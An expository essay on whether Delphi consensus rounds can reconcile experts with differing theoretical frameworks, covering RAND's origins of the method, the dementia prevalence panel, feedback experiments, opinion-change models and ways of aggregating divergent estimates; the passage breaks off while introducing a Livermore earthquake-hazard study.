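# Whether Delphi consensus rounds can reconcile experts who disagree on theoretical frameworks

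## What a Delphi study is and what kinds of disagreement it meets

A Delphi study surveys a panel of experts in two or more rounds. The experts answer the same questions each time, and nobody on the panel learns who gave which answer. Between rounds, the organisers send everyone a summary of the panel's answers, often with the reasons behind them, and each expert may then change their answer. After the last round, the organisers combine the individual answers into one, usually by taking the mean or the median (the middle answer when ranked). Researchers use the method when measurements are missing or insufficient, for instance to estimate how common a disease is in a region without surveys, or when a technology will arrive.

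Answers usually move closer together from one round to the next, which is known as convergence. Convergence need not mean agreement. An expert may change an answer because a colleague gave a good reason, or only because it is uncomfortable to differ from everyone else. Two experts may also settle on the same number while holding incompatible views of what produces it. So we can't tell from a narrower spread alone whether the experts have resolved their disagreement, or whether the new number is any better than the old ones. Both questions are harder to answer when the experts disagree about theory, as people who forecast the arrival and dangers of advanced AI often do.

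### The procedure

The organisers begin by choosing the panel. Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, an early guide to the method, suggested selecting experts by their standing among peers, years of experience, access to relevant information or own estimate of their competence. Rowe and Wright, in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, a review of the experimental work, recommend five to 20 people from different specialities who together cover the problem. A panel chosen for variety is also more likely to include people trained in rival theories.

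Helmer (1967), in *Analysis of the Future*, illustrated the method with a 1964 forecasting study in which experts estimated the year a machine would be able to understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. In the first round each expert named a year, and the answers ran as late as 2100. The organisers calculated the median and the interquartile range, the span that holds the middle half of the answers, and sent both to everyone. In the second round the experts reconsidered, and anyone whose new answer lay outside the middle half had to give a reason. The third questionnaire included a short summary of those reasons. The experts revised again, and those who remained outside the middle half had to explain why the opposing arguments had not persuaded them. The fourth questionnaire included these criticisms, and the experts gave their final answers. The final median was 1990, with an interquartile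 range of 1985 to 2000.

Helmer presumed that convincing arguments had made the answers converge, but his own account also gives another cause. Having to justify an unusual answer led people without strong convictions to move towards the median, while people who thought they had a good argument tended to keep their answers. The date the panel converged on was also wrong, since no machine could do this in 1990 or in 2000.

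Later studies are mostly shorter. Rowe and Wright think three rounds are generally enough. They advise organisers to share reasons from every panellist, including those near the middle, because people who give similar figures may have different reasons for them. They consider four features essential: anonymity, repetition, feedback controlled by the organisers, and a statistical group answer. In *The Delphi Method*, an early collection of work on the subject, Linstone and Turoff (1975) define Delphi more loosely as a way of structuring communication so that a group can deal with a complex problem. By that definition, a Delphi study need not seek consensus.

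### Why RAND researchers devised it

The Delphi method comes from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California. In the 1950s its analysts, many of them working for the US Air Force, often faced questions for which they had neither good data nor a reliable theory. The usual approach was to have experts meet and discuss the question. Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, listed three problems with such meetings: the member who talks most tends to sway the outcome, whether or not they know most; irrelevant talk obscures the relevant; and the group presses everyone to compromise. Helmer added that people dislike abandoning an opinion they have voiced in public. The Delphi procedure addresses these problems separately. Anonymity weakens the influence of the dominant talker and lets people change their minds without losing face. Written summaries keep out most of the irrelevant talk. Taking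 a median at the end means that nobody has to give in, so Dalkey treated a spread of opinion in the final round as normal.

Dalkey and Helmer (1963) wrote in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* that they had devised the method to obtain the most reliable consensus of a group of experts. They described an experiment from about ten years earlier in which seven experts took the view of a Soviet planner, chose American industrial targets and estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a given amount. By Brown's account, the largest estimate was about 100 times the smallest in the first round and about three times the smallest in the last. The estimates converged even though the experts chose quite different targets, with only the steel industry in common.

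RAND, which invented Delphi, later published a critique of it. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, though possibly of some value as an informal exercise.

### Counting people with dementia

A better case for the method comes from epidemiology. In the early 2000s, North America, Europe, Japan and Australia had several good surveys of dementia, while large parts of the world had few or none. Alzheimer's Disease International, the umbrella body for national Alzheimer's associations, convened 12 experts to fill the gap. *Global prevalence of dementia* (Ferri, Prince and colleagues, 2005) reported the result in *The Lancet*.

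Ferri and Prince first searched the literature from 1980 to 2004 for population-based surveys. They sent all 12 panellists the same document, which covered 14 world regions and gave each survey's methods, results by age and any apparent weakness in design. Each panellist then estimated the percentage of people with dementia in six age bands in every region, 84 figures in all, using any reasoning they liked. Experts who worked together gave a joint answer, so there were ten sets of estimates. Everyone then received a spreadsheet with all the estimates, the group mean and any comments. They could recognise their own figures but could not tell whose the others were. Everyone answered the second round.

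Ferri and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which equals 1 when all the experts give the same figures and falls as differences between experts account for more of the variation. Agreement was high from the start in 13 of the regions, with coefficients between 0.88 and 0.99. The exception was the group of African countries with the highest mortality, where the coefficient rose from 0.62 to 0.80 after one round of feedback. The researchers used the final means to calculate that 24.3 million people had dementia in 2001 and to project 81.1 million for 2040.

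This produced a usable figure from thin evidence, but the rise from 0.62 to 0.80 is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. With so few estimates, the 95% confidence intervals are very wide (0.17 to 0.94 before feedback and 0.56 to 0.96 after) and overlap considerably. Much disagreement also remained. For people aged 85 and over in those African countries, the final mean was 14.9%, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the mean) of 7.2 percentage points, compared with a mean of 24.8% and a standard deviation of 1.0 in western Europe.

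The panel's agreement could not make up for the missing surveys. The panel seemed to rely heavily on a single good study from sub-Saharan Africa and, for South Asia, to give more weight to a survey in rural northern India that had found low rates than to surveys in the south that had found higher ones. Ferri and colleagues warned that some of the estimates might be "reliable but invalid", meaning that the experts agreed but were wrong. In comments on Alzforum, a website for Alzheimer's researchers, Deborah Blacker suggested that the low rates in poorer regions could come from using Western assessment tools there. Bengt Winblad also commented there that his group had already published a figure of 24.2 million for the year 2000, so the panel had added little to what was known about the world total. *The global prevalence of dementia* (2013), a later meta-analysis of more surveys, put the age-standardised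 rate among people over 60 at 5% to 7% in most regions, which makes regional gaps as wide as the panel's less likely.

The dementia experts shared two things that many panels lack. They were all estimating the same quantity, the percentage of people in an age band who had dementia. They also had the same body of evidence and roughly agreed that population surveys, whether well or badly conducted, counted as evidence. An expert who saw that colleagues had given lower figures could go back to the same tables and work out which survey they had relied on. The expert could then move from, say, 18% to 15% without giving up a theory of what causes dementia.

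Even here it is hard to know how far the experts changed their minds. In *Overcoming Expert Disagreement In A Delphi Process*, the philosopher Elisabetta Lalumera (2015) examines the study as a case of disagreement between equals. Lalumera argues that the panellists probably compromised, but that compromising need not mean believing the new figure. An expert can accept a number as a basis for action while still thinking the evidence insufficient, perhaps because patients will get better care with an agreed number than with none.

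### Five sources of disagreement

Some panels do not converge. Helmer mentions a few whose answers clustered around two values, as if two schools of thought had formed. He guessed that the two camps either had different data or interpreted the same data differently. Murray Turoff, in a chapter of the Linstone and Turoff collection, wanted organisers to find out whether people disagreed because they lacked information or because their interests differed. Researchers who study how people judge and label data make related distinctions. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) separates ambiguity from disagreement. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the causes of disagreement into the data, the task and the people doing it, and warns that these causes can interact.

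For a Delphi panel, five sources are worth keeping apart. Dementia can illustrate all of them, with some invented experts.

1. Different information: one expert has seen an unpublished survey from Kenya that the others do not know exists.
2. Different readings of the question: one expert counts mild dementia, and another counts only people who can no longer manage daily life.
3. Different values: two experts who agree on every figure disagree over whether a health ministry should pay for carers now or for research that may help the next generation.
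4. Different weights on the same evidence: two experts have read the same Indian surveys, and one puts more trust in the northern survey while the other puts more in the southern ones.
5. Different theoretical frameworks: one expert holds that dementia follows from ageing itself, so that a very low count in an African village shows that the survey missed cases, while another holds that heart disease and its causes largely drive dementia, so that the same count shows a population at lower risk.

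A theoretical framework is the set of assumptions an expert uses to decide which causes matter and what a piece of evidence shows. Differences in framework are easy to confuse with differences in how much weight experts give the evidence, because in both cases two people look at the same table and write down different numbers. One way to tell them apart is to imagine a larger and more careful survey. Experts who differ only in the weight they give existing surveys would agree on how to interpret it, so its results should bring their estimates closer together. Experts with different frameworks may still disagree about what it shows. If it uses the same diagnostic test and again finds few cases, the believer in ageing will again suspect the test.

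A summary of other people's answers could in principle remove a difference in information, provided that it includes reasons. Once the Kenyan survey is in the summary, everybody has it. A median alone only hints that somebody else may know something. Comments can also help to remove differences in how experts read the question. If one panellist mentions leaving out mild cases, the organisers can reword the question for the next round. When experts weigh the evidence differently, a summary may resolve part of the disagreement. An expert can learn from it of a flaw in a favourite survey, or take colleagues' distrust of that survey as some reason to distrust it too. The expert can also consider all this and reasonably keep the old weighting.

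Feedback is less likely to reconcile experts who differ in values or frameworks. A tally of what other people prefer does not show anyone that their own preference is mistaken, and in *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) mentioned some evidence that feedback produces very little convergence when people state personal values. Frameworks are even harder to shift this way, because experts interpret the summary through them. When the believer in ageing learns that most of the panel puts the African rate far below the European one, that expert will naturally conclude that most of the panel has trusted bad surveys. An argument against the framework might change the expert's mind, but a report of the others' answers does not provide one.

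The panellists' estimates can converge anyway. Dalkey attributed this to social pressure, rethinking and the transfer of information, but could not yet say how much each contributed. Linstone and Turoff add that if the organisers ignore a disagreement, discouraged dissenters drop out and leave an artificial consensus. Helmer hoped that when a panel had split in two, several more rounds might make it possible to find and eliminate the basic cause. That is a reasonable hope when the cause is a missing survey or an ambiguous word. But when panellists have fundamental grounds for their different forecasts, Rowe and Wright consider it a mistake to hold more rounds to try to force a consensus.

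## How feedback between rounds changes experts' answers

Suppose five experts forecast how many years a technology will take to arrive, and they answer 5, 8, 10, 40 and 60. Before the second round, the organisers must decide what to show them. *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (2015) lists individual estimates, summary statistics and sets of arguments as the usual choices. The experts can learn something about their colleagues from any of these, but they may not learn anything about the technology.

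### What panellists can learn from feedback

Organisers usually send the median and the two quartiles, which are the answers that bound the middle half. For these five forecasts the median is 10 and the quartiles are 8 and 40. The expert who said 60 learns that at least half of the panel expects the technology within ten years, but can't see that nobody gave an answer between 10 and 40. A histogram or a list of the answers would show that the panel has split into a group of three and a group of two. It would also show that the median is the highest answer in the larger group, not a middle position between the two groups.

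Experts can't work out from any of these figures why their colleagues disagree, so they also need written reasons. Brown describes a RAND panel that forecast the world's population in 2000 and had to explain its figures. Some members expected the birth rate to fall from 36 per 1,000 people to as little as 15, and others only to 26. Their forecasts for the death rate, then 19 per 1,000, ran from 10 to 17. A member who expected 25 births and 15 deaths per 1,000 and another who expected 20 births and 10 deaths would both forecast growth of 10 per 1,000, so a summary of their population figures would show them in agreement. If they saw each other's reasons, they could tell that they disagreed about both births and deaths.

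Reasons take longer to write and read than numbers. The organisers also normally edit the reasons, so panellists see only a summary of their colleagues' arguments.

### Convergence without learning

It helps to know what convergence looks like when nobody learns anything about the question. Suppose that after each round every expert moves 40% of the way from their current answer to the panel's median:

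new answer = 0.6 × current answer + 0.4 × median

The five forecasts become 7, 8.8, 10, 28 and 40, so the range falls from 55 years to 33. The range is 19.8 years after a second revision and less than one year after eight.

Now suppose that the experts remain attached to what they said at the start. Each time, they give 60% of the weight to their first answer and 40% to the median:

new answer = 0.6 × first answer + 0.4 × median

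The first revision produces the same numbers as before, and the range again falls to 33 years. But this time it stays there, because the first answers and the median never change.

| First answer | After one revision, under either rule | After two revisions, moving from the current answer | After two revisions, keeping weight on the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 8.2 | 7 |
| 8 | 8.8 | 9.3 | 8.8 |
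| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 40 | 28 | 20.8 | 28 |
| 60 | 40 | 28 | 40 |
| Range: 55 | 33 | 19.8 | 33 |

Both rules are close relatives of well-known models of opinion change. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described a group in which everyone's new opinion is a weighted average of the whole group's current opinions:

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here xⱼ(t) is person j's opinion at time t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to it. Each person's weights add up to 1. If everybody gives at least some weight to everybody else, and the weights don't change, the group ends up with a single opinion. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen later added an attachment to the starting opinion:

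xᵢ(t+1) = sᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + (1 − sᵢ) xᵢ(0)

The number sᵢ is person i's susceptibility to influence. When every sᵢ is below 1, people who start with different opinions generally keep some of their differences, however long the process continues.

These models use averages, whereas the five experts were sent the median. The mean of their forecasts is 24.6 years. If the organisers had sent the mean instead, and everyone had moved 40% of the way towards it each round, the range would have shrunk just as fast, from 55 to 33 to 19.8 years. But the panel would have been converging on about 25 years instead of 10, only because the organisers chose a different statistic.

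The organisers' choice of final statistic can also make experts appear to have changed their minds. When the experts keep moving from their current answers towards the median, the median stays at 10, but the mean drops from 24.6 to 18.8 and then to 15.3. A study that reported the mean would appear to have found that the technology was coming nine years sooner, even though the formula for revising the answers uses no information about the technology.

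Telling the two rules apart takes at least three rounds, which is one reason organisers need to think about when to stop. Even then, real panels are hard to classify. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reported that answers in the RAND studies kept converging over the rounds, but mostly between the first and the second. That could describe experts who move from their current answers, since their range falls by 22 years at the first revision and by 13 at the second, but it could also describe a panel in which some people stay attached to their first answers. Rowe and Wright note that panellists may eventually settle on their own estimates and refuse to move closer to the average, which fits the Friedkin and Johnsen model better. Theorems about agreement between ideally rational people address the separate question of whether an expert *should* move on learning a colleague's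 figure.

### The bombing estimates

Seven experts estimated for RAND how many atomic bombs would cripple American munitions production, and their answers changed greatly between rounds. They were four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. Their first answers ranged from 50 bombs to 5,000, and their last from 167 to 360. The largest final answer was therefore about twice the smallest, not three times as in Brown's account. Whoever started at 50 more than tripled their estimate, and whoever started at 5,000 cut theirs by more than 92%.

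Both extremes moved inwards, as they would under either of the averaging rules. But these experts had more to consider than one another's numbers. They answered five questionnaires about a week apart. After the first, the researchers interviewed each expert, who had to reconstruct the reasoning behind the estimate and break the total down by industry. After the third, they held more interviews to clear up ambiguities. An economist who has to estimate the number of bombs needed for the steel industry, and then for each other industry, may well find that the original total was implausible. Dalkey thought one of the exercise's most valuable by-products was the outline of a model, which the researchers later worked out in detail.

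We can't separate the effect of this rethinking from the effect of feedback, because no comparison group answered the same questions without feedback. We also can't check the final estimates, because the Soviet Union never carried out the attack. To find out whether convergence improves accuracy, the RAND researchers needed questions whose answers they could look up.

### Questions with known answers

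In a small test in 1964, members of RAND's staff answered 20 questions whose answers could be found in an almanac. Dalkey reports that 23 people received feedback between rounds and 11 did not. The researchers only asked the 11 to think again, without reminding them of their previous answers. Each group's answers converged by a similar amount on all but two questions, and the people without feedback were just as accurate in the second round. Brown, describing what appears to be the same test, reports that the feedback group reached a sharper consensus over its four rounds but was no more accurate by the second round.

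Much of the convergence in a Delphi study may come from people reconsidering a hasty first answer. Feedback also had some effect. In the group that received it, the middle half of the second-round answers always fell within the middle half of the first-round answers. Without feedback, this happened on only 13 of the 20 questions.

In the main series of experiments, in 1968, Dalkey and colleagues at RAND paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to estimate quantities such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965 or the number of women marines at the end of the Second World War. The students didn't know the answers but knew enough to guess. In the first round, the highest answer to a question was often 10,000 times the lowest. Between rounds, the students saw the median and quartiles of the group's answers.

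Between the first and second rounds, the group's median became more accurate on 89 questions, stayed the same on 80 and became less accurate on 51. Dalkey calculated that a result this lopsided would have a probability below 1% if improvement and deterioration were equally likely. The gain was still modest, since the median got worse on more than a third of the questions where it changed. Comparing two rounds of the same groups also can't show how much of the gain the students would have made just by thinking again.

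Individual students' estimates improved far more than the medians did, mainly because students with wild first guesses moved towards the rest. A decision-maker would benefit much less than the students from the later rounds, because the first-round median was already nearly as good as the final one.

#### Who moved

Students were more likely to change an answer the further it lay from the median. The relationship was roughly linear out to about twice the distance between the median and the quartile on that side, and erratic beyond that. Many students moved exactly to the nearest quartile, as if to join the middle half of the group with as little effort as possible.

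Dalkey divided the students on each question into "holdouts", who kept their answers, and "swingers", who changed them. The holdouts' first answers were more often near the median and were more accurate on average. This suggests how convergence alone could improve the group's mean. The group's mean lies between those of the holdouts and the swingers, so when the swingers move towards the group, its mean shifts towards the holdouts' more accurate answers.

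The explanation is incomplete, as Dalkey recognised. If people only moved towards the median without crossing it, the median would never change, so it can improve only if some of them cross to the other side. The explanation also implies that wherever the holdouts began closer to the truth than the whole group, they should have stayed closer, but the number of questions on which the whole group did better than its holdouts rose from 94 to 125. Students whose first answers were further from the truth also tended to move more, even compared with others who started equally far from the median. Dalkey compared the process to two forces acting on each answer, a "pull of the median" and a much weaker pull of the true answer. The second might reflect knowledge that the students had failed to use the first time, but he couldn't explain how feedback brought it out.

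#### When agreement becomes misleading

In the first round, the average error of the median grew roughly in proportion to the standard deviation of the answers, so when the students had independently given similar answers, their median was usually closer to the truth.

After feedback, agreement among the experts was a weaker sign of accuracy. For any given spread of answers, the error was larger in the second round than in the first. Dalkey concluded that the answers had converged too much, because "the increase in accuracy is not commensurate with the reduction in spread". Someone who judged a narrow range of second-round answers by the accuracy of equally narrow first-round ranges would therefore trust it too much. When the first-round median was already very accurate, revision tended to make it worse.

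He suggested, among other remedies, telling each student only their percentile, for instance that 90% of the group had given a lower answer, instead of the median. Students would then have a reason to reconsider but no median to copy.

#### Compared with what?

Questionnaires did somewhat better than meetings. When ten graduate students answered 20 questions in two groups of five, alternating between methods, the questionnaire median was closer to the truth on 13 questions and the discussion consensus was closer on seven. In another experiment that Dalkey describes, Robert Campbell had students in two graduate seminars forecast 16 economic series. Students who used Delphi were more accurate on 13 series, and those who used their ordinary methods were more accurate on two. When Campbell then had the Delphi groups discuss some of the series face to face, most of their forecasts got worse.

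A group can also avoid the problems of a meeting without feedback, if the organisers collect one private answer from each person and take the average. Rowe and Wright found 16 published comparisons of Delphi with this kind of pooling. Delphi did better in 12, worse in two and equally well in two. But they also cite experiments from the 1980s in which the comparison group answered several times without seeing anyone else's answers, and in those the feedback was useless or even harmful. Together with the 1964 test at RAND, these results suggest that some of Delphi's advantage over simple pooling comes from asking people more than once.

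### Whether reasons help

Most of the feedback consisted only of averages. Rowe and Wright are not surprised that it helped little, since a panellist who sees only a median cannot judge whether the people who gave the answers are knowledgeable. The obvious improvement is to include the panellists' reasons for their answers.

Dalkey's attempts to improve accuracy by sharing experts' reasons were disappointing. In an experiment with ten graduate students, the organisers circulated a summary of the students' reasons, and the answers were most accurate in the second round and got worse afterwards. There was no comparison group, and the students may have been tired, because they completed all the rounds for five questions in a single afternoon. A second experiment had a comparison group that saw only statistics. In the other group, students whose answers fell outside the middle half explained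 them, and everyone saw a summary of the explanations before the third round. This group improved no more than the comparison group.

In an experiment Rowe and Wright published in 1996, one group revised their forecasts without feedback, another saw means and medians, and a third saw reasons but no averages. Those who saw reasons improved the most. They were the least likely to change their forecasts, but when they did, they tended to move towards the right answer. The other groups made larger changes that didn't tend to bring them closer to it.

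Rowe and Wright interpret this using a distinction from social psychology between normative influence, the pressure to fit in with other people, and informational influence, which comes from treating what others say as evidence. In their view, a median exerts mostly normative influence, and a set of reasons mostly informational influence. Informational influence changes fewer experts' answers but moves them in a better direction.

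The two sets of results may not conflict. It's hard to give a useful reason for a guess about telephones in Africa, whereas a forecaster can point to a trend or an upcoming event. Dalkey's students also heard reasons only from people whose answers fell outside the middle half, and they always saw the statistics too, so they could have ignored the reasons and followed the median. That possibility is a problem for the usual advice to send the average with everyone's reasons. Rowe and Wright recommend this, but the group that did best in their own experiment saw no average. They mention a 1974 study by Best in which people who saw both were more accurate than people who saw only averages. This gives some support for adding reasons to a median, but it doesn't show whether organisers would do better to drop the median.

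#### When reasons pull a panel apart

Sharing reasons doesn't always bring experts' answers closer together. *The Use of the Delphi Method Within the Defense Department*, a 1974 student paper by Eisbernd, describes a demonstration that Olaf Helmer gave at a conference in 1967. Over four rounds in one day, Helmer asked 23 people who had rated themselves as relatively expert when nuclear fusion power would become commercially competitive with hydroelectric power.

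The median date for fusion hardly changed. It went from 1990 to 1985, stayed there for a round and then returned to 1990. But the middle half of the answers spread out, from 1979–2005 in the first round to 1977–2025 in the second, when the panel had seen only statistics, and 1985–2030 in the last. One side argued that water shortages and rising demand for power would force the development of fusion. The other replied that nobody had shown that a fusion plasma could be contained, and that fusion's real competitor was fission.

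The wider range was the better forecast. Fusion wasn't competitive in 1990 or in 2005, so the people who moved their dates towards 2030 were going in the right direction. Anyone who measured the study's success by convergence would have counted this as a failure.

Eisbernd could also see from the written arguments that some panellists had confused fusion with fission. Eisbernd thought the question itself conflated when fusion power would be possible with when it would be cheap enough. A table of medians and quartiles would not have shown either problem. The organisers still left the wording unchanged.

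#### Majorities and confidence

An expert deciding how much to trust a colleague's argument may go by things other than its quality. *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures* examines the roles of majority influence, expertise and confidence. In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright review research in social psychology and warn that confidence may be a sign of status, not knowledge. If so, telling the panel how sure everyone is would not reliably show who is best informed. Bolger and Wright conclude that pressures towards consensus remain in Delphi despite anonymity, and that these may keep the panel from improving as much as it could.

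In *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, participants answered multiple-choice questions several times and saw only a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Social influence was substantial even though the experimenters rewarded people for admitting that they didn't know, and even though some of the questions were logic problems that people could in principle have worked out for themselves.

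Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues (2011), in *Does the Delphi process lead to increased accuracy in group-based judgmental forecasts*, asked whether Delphi improves accuracy or simply induces consensus. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, separated the two by distinguishing any change of opinion from a change for the better. In their experiment, people made a forecast, saw other opinions and then revised it. They varied the size of the group and the diversity of its opinions. Because they didn't need real, interacting groups, they had more control over what each person saw.

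People were less likely to change their forecasts when the group was medium-sized than when it was small or large, but group size had no effect on how much their forecasts improved. An organiser who doubled the size of the panel might therefore see more people revise their answers and take this as a sign that the process was working, without getting a better forecast.

### Sackman's objection

Harold Sackman was the harshest critic of all this. In a 1974 assessment for RAND that drew on about 150 Delphi studies, he said he thought they had produced "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". He asked whether organisers encouraged panellists to conform, and whether it was misleading to publish only the interquartile range instead of the full spread of answers. He also asked whether organisers should publish the first round, so that readers could see how far apart the experts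 had been before anyone influenced them.

In the 1930s, before Delphi existed, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif showed that suggestion can produce agreement. He used the autokinetic effect, an optical illusion in which a stationary point of light in a dark room seems to drift. Sherif asked people how far the light had moved, and their estimates converged when they heard one another's. Since people can agree on the size of a movement that never happened, a panel's agreement about the year 2050 is by itself evidence only that its members have heard from one another.

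In the 1964 test, people who heard from no one else still converged, so group suggestion can't explain all convergence. Defenders of Delphi can cite this result, but it doesn't support feedback very much, because these people were also just as accurate as those who received feedback.

A better reply relies on Dalkey's holdouts, the panelists who keep their answers between rounds. If the holdouts know the most about a question and less informed panelists move towards them, the panel's mean can become more accurate even if the movers are only following the crowd and have learned nothing about the question. Social pressure would then help by giving the better informed more influence.

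Whether feedback makes the panel more accurate depends on whether the better-informed experts are near the middle. In the example of the five forecasts, if the experts who said 5, 8 and 10 years hold firm while the other two move 40% of the way to the median, to 28 and 40, the panel's mean falls from 24.6 years to 18.2. If the technology arrives after 12 years, the error falls from 12.6 years to 6.2. If it arrives after 50 years, the error grows from 25.4 years to 31.8. The spread of answers narrows by the same amount in both cases.

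Rowe and Wright cite a 1971 experiment in which Jolson and Rossow gave almanac questions to separate panels of computing staff and naval personnel. The panels' answers became more accurate over the rounds when the questions came from their own field, and less accurate when the questions came from outside it. We would expect this result if convergence helps only when people know enough for their first answers to cluster around the truth.

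Yaniv (2012) models an estimate as the sum of the truth, a random error and a constant bias, meaning a consistent tendency to guess too high or too low. Averaging several people's estimates reduces the random error, because some guess too high and others too low, but it doesn't reduce a bias they all share. Convergence before the averaging doesn't remove that bias either. If five experts each move 40% of the way towards the mean, the mean and its error stay the same, but the range of answers shrinks by 40%. Anyone who used that range to judge the uncertainty would conclude that the forecast had become much more reliable.

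Experts who share a theoretical framework may well share a bias, because they leave out the same causes or misread the same evidence. If three of the five forecasters belong to one school and two to another, the median falls among the larger school's answers, and its members have little reason to move. They will look like Dalkey's holdouts, but only because the organisers happened to recruit more of them. Convergence then improves the forecast if the larger school is right and worsens it if the smaller one is. The students in the RAND experiments had no rival theories about telephones in Africa, so their results are a poor guide to which outcome is more likely.

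## How unusual answers are treated

In the classic form of Delphi, experts whose answers fall outside the middle half of the panel's answers must either justify them or change them, while the other experts don't have to write anything. Helmer's forecast of machine intelligence used this rule, which Rowe and Wright describe as part of the standard procedure.

If nine experts expect a technology in about ten years and a tenth expects it in 60, the tenth probably has reasons the others haven't considered. A ninth explanation of the popular answer would probably add little.

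But the rule also makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. The burden is heaviest for experts with an unusual theoretical framework, because the framework affects their answers to many questions. In a study with 40 questions, such an expert might have to write 40 defences, and could avoid each one by moving their answer to the nearest quartile, as many of Dalkey's students did.

The rule can also pick out the wrong people. If five experts forecast 5, 8, 10, 40 and 60 years, the quartiles are 8 and 40, so the experts who said 5 and 60 must explain themselves. The expert who said 40 doesn't have to, despite being 30 years away from the nearest member of the majority.

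In the version Brown describes, everyone gave reasons in the second round and criticised the panel's reasons in the third. The last questionnaire described both majority and minority opinions. This version shares the work more evenly than asking only the outliers for reasons. Rowe and Wright tentatively advise asking everyone, and they call for an experiment to compare the two approaches.

### Conforming, holding out and leaving

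An outlier who sees the panel's answers can keep their own, move towards the group, or react against the majority and move further away. In *More of an art than a science*, a review of Delphi's design, Drumm, Bradley and Moriarty (2021) report that the people who start furthest from the mean tend to move the most, as Dalkey's students did, though some of them might have moved without any feedback.

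Other outliers may leave the panel. Rowe and Wright note that panellists tend to drop out after each round. This should improve the forecast if the least capable people leave, but Rowe and Wright consider the question open because those who leave may just be the busiest or most impatient. Linstone and Turoff's warning that discouraged dissenters drop out is therefore plausible, especially when dissent means extra work, but we don't know how often it happens.

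A panel can appear to move towards consensus because a few experts have left. Suppose five experts answer 5, 8, 10, 40 and 60 years in the first round, then the two with the highest answers leave and the other three repeat theirs. The range falls from 55 years to 5 and the median from 10 to 8, although nobody has changed their mind. Organisers can detect this by comparing the first answers of those who left with those of the people who stayed. They can also measure convergence only among people who answered both rounds, which in this example would show a range of five years each time.

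### Finding out why an answer is unusual

The expert who said 60 years might have misread the question, perhaps taking "arrive" to mean "reach most homes" when everyone else was thinking of a working prototype. The expert might instead know something the others don't, such as that a crucial component has just failed its tests. Or the expert might have a different theory of how technologies develop, and think that the laboratory progress the others extrapolate from is a poor guide to when anything will work outside the laboratory.

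Organisers can clear up a misreading or share a missing fact before the next round, but they should record a difference in framework, along with the assumptions behind it. Panellists are anonymous to one another but usually not to the organisers, so a facilitator can look for the cause by asking the expert privately:

- What do you take the question to mean, and what else would have to be true if your answer were right?
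- What have you seen that the others may not have, and would they agree with you if they saw it?
- What result would change your mind, and would the others interpret that result in the same way?
- If you accepted the others' main assumption, what would your answer be?

If an expert answers the last question with "about ten years, like everyone else", the disagreement is about the assumption. The answers can also reveal more than one source of disagreement, such as private information and an unusual theory about what it means.

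It makes sense to check for misreadings first. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), a guide to using experts to estimate earthquake hazard, reports that misinterpretation of the problem was a major cause of apparent disagreement in past exercises. It recommends that panellists explain one another's reasoning back to the person who gave it, whether or not they agree. It also recommends that the facilitator find out whether experts disagree about the underlying hypotheses, the interpretation of data, the values of particular quantities or the amount of uncertainty.

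### How averaging treats a minority

After the last round, the organisers' choice of average determines how much an outlier affects the result. Suppose five experts put the probability of a disaster at 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 20% and 25%. (Sceptical and concerned experts on AI risk can be about this far apart.) The median is 0.2%, the mean is about 9.1% and a third option, the geometric mean of odds, gives about 1.1%. To calculate the geometric mean of odds, the organisers convert each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiply the five odds together, take the fifth root and convert the result back into a probability.

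The three averages respond very differently when one expert gives a different answer:

| Change to the five answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| 25% becomes 90% | 0.2% | 22.1% | 2.1% |
| One 0.1% becomes 0.0001% | 0.2% | 9.1% | 0.3% |
| 0.2% becomes 20% | 20% | 13.0% | 2.8% |

Organisers who report the median are in effect holding a vote between the two camps. They count how many people are in the minority but ignore how worried they are. But if one person changes sides, the group's answer rises a hundredfold.

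The mean is the probability we'd get, on average, by choosing one of the five experts at random and adopting their answer. It makes sense if each expert is equally likely to be right, which here gives the minority's view a 40% chance. The minority's average is 22.5% and the majority's is about 0.13%, so the mean is 0.4 × 22.5% + 0.6 × 0.13%, or about 9.1%. But the 40% comes only from how many experts the organisers recruited from each camp. Someone who gave the minority's view a 1% chance would arrive at about 0.4%.

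The geometric mean of odds measures how far apart answers are by the ratio of their odds. It suits someone who thinks both camps have some of the relevant evidence and the best estimate lies between them. Conveniently, if new evidence doubles every expert's odds, the group's odds double too. But this method gives great influence to anyone who is extremely confident that the disaster won't happen, and a single answer of zero makes the result zero. Neither camp believes 1.1%, and if their theories are incompatible, there may be no good reason to expect the truth to lie between their estimates.

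Rowe and Wright suggest using the median, or a mean that leaves out the extreme values, because extremes can distort an ordinary mean. This is sensible when the extreme answers are mistakes, but harder to justify when a minority has a different theory. Leaving out the extremes also may not remove the minority's influence. If the organisers drop the highest and lowest of these five answers, the mean is still 6.8%. They can show the split by publishing all five.

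### An unusual model of earthquakes

In the 1980s, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated how likely earthquake shaking was to exceed a given strength in any year at 69 nuclear power plant sites in the eastern United States. Sobel's *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* reports that 11 experts estimated where and how often earthquakes would occur. Five others provided models of how strongly the ground would shake at various distances from an earthquake. Livermore paired every expert in the first group with every expert in the second, so each ground-motion expert was in 11 of the 55 pairs.

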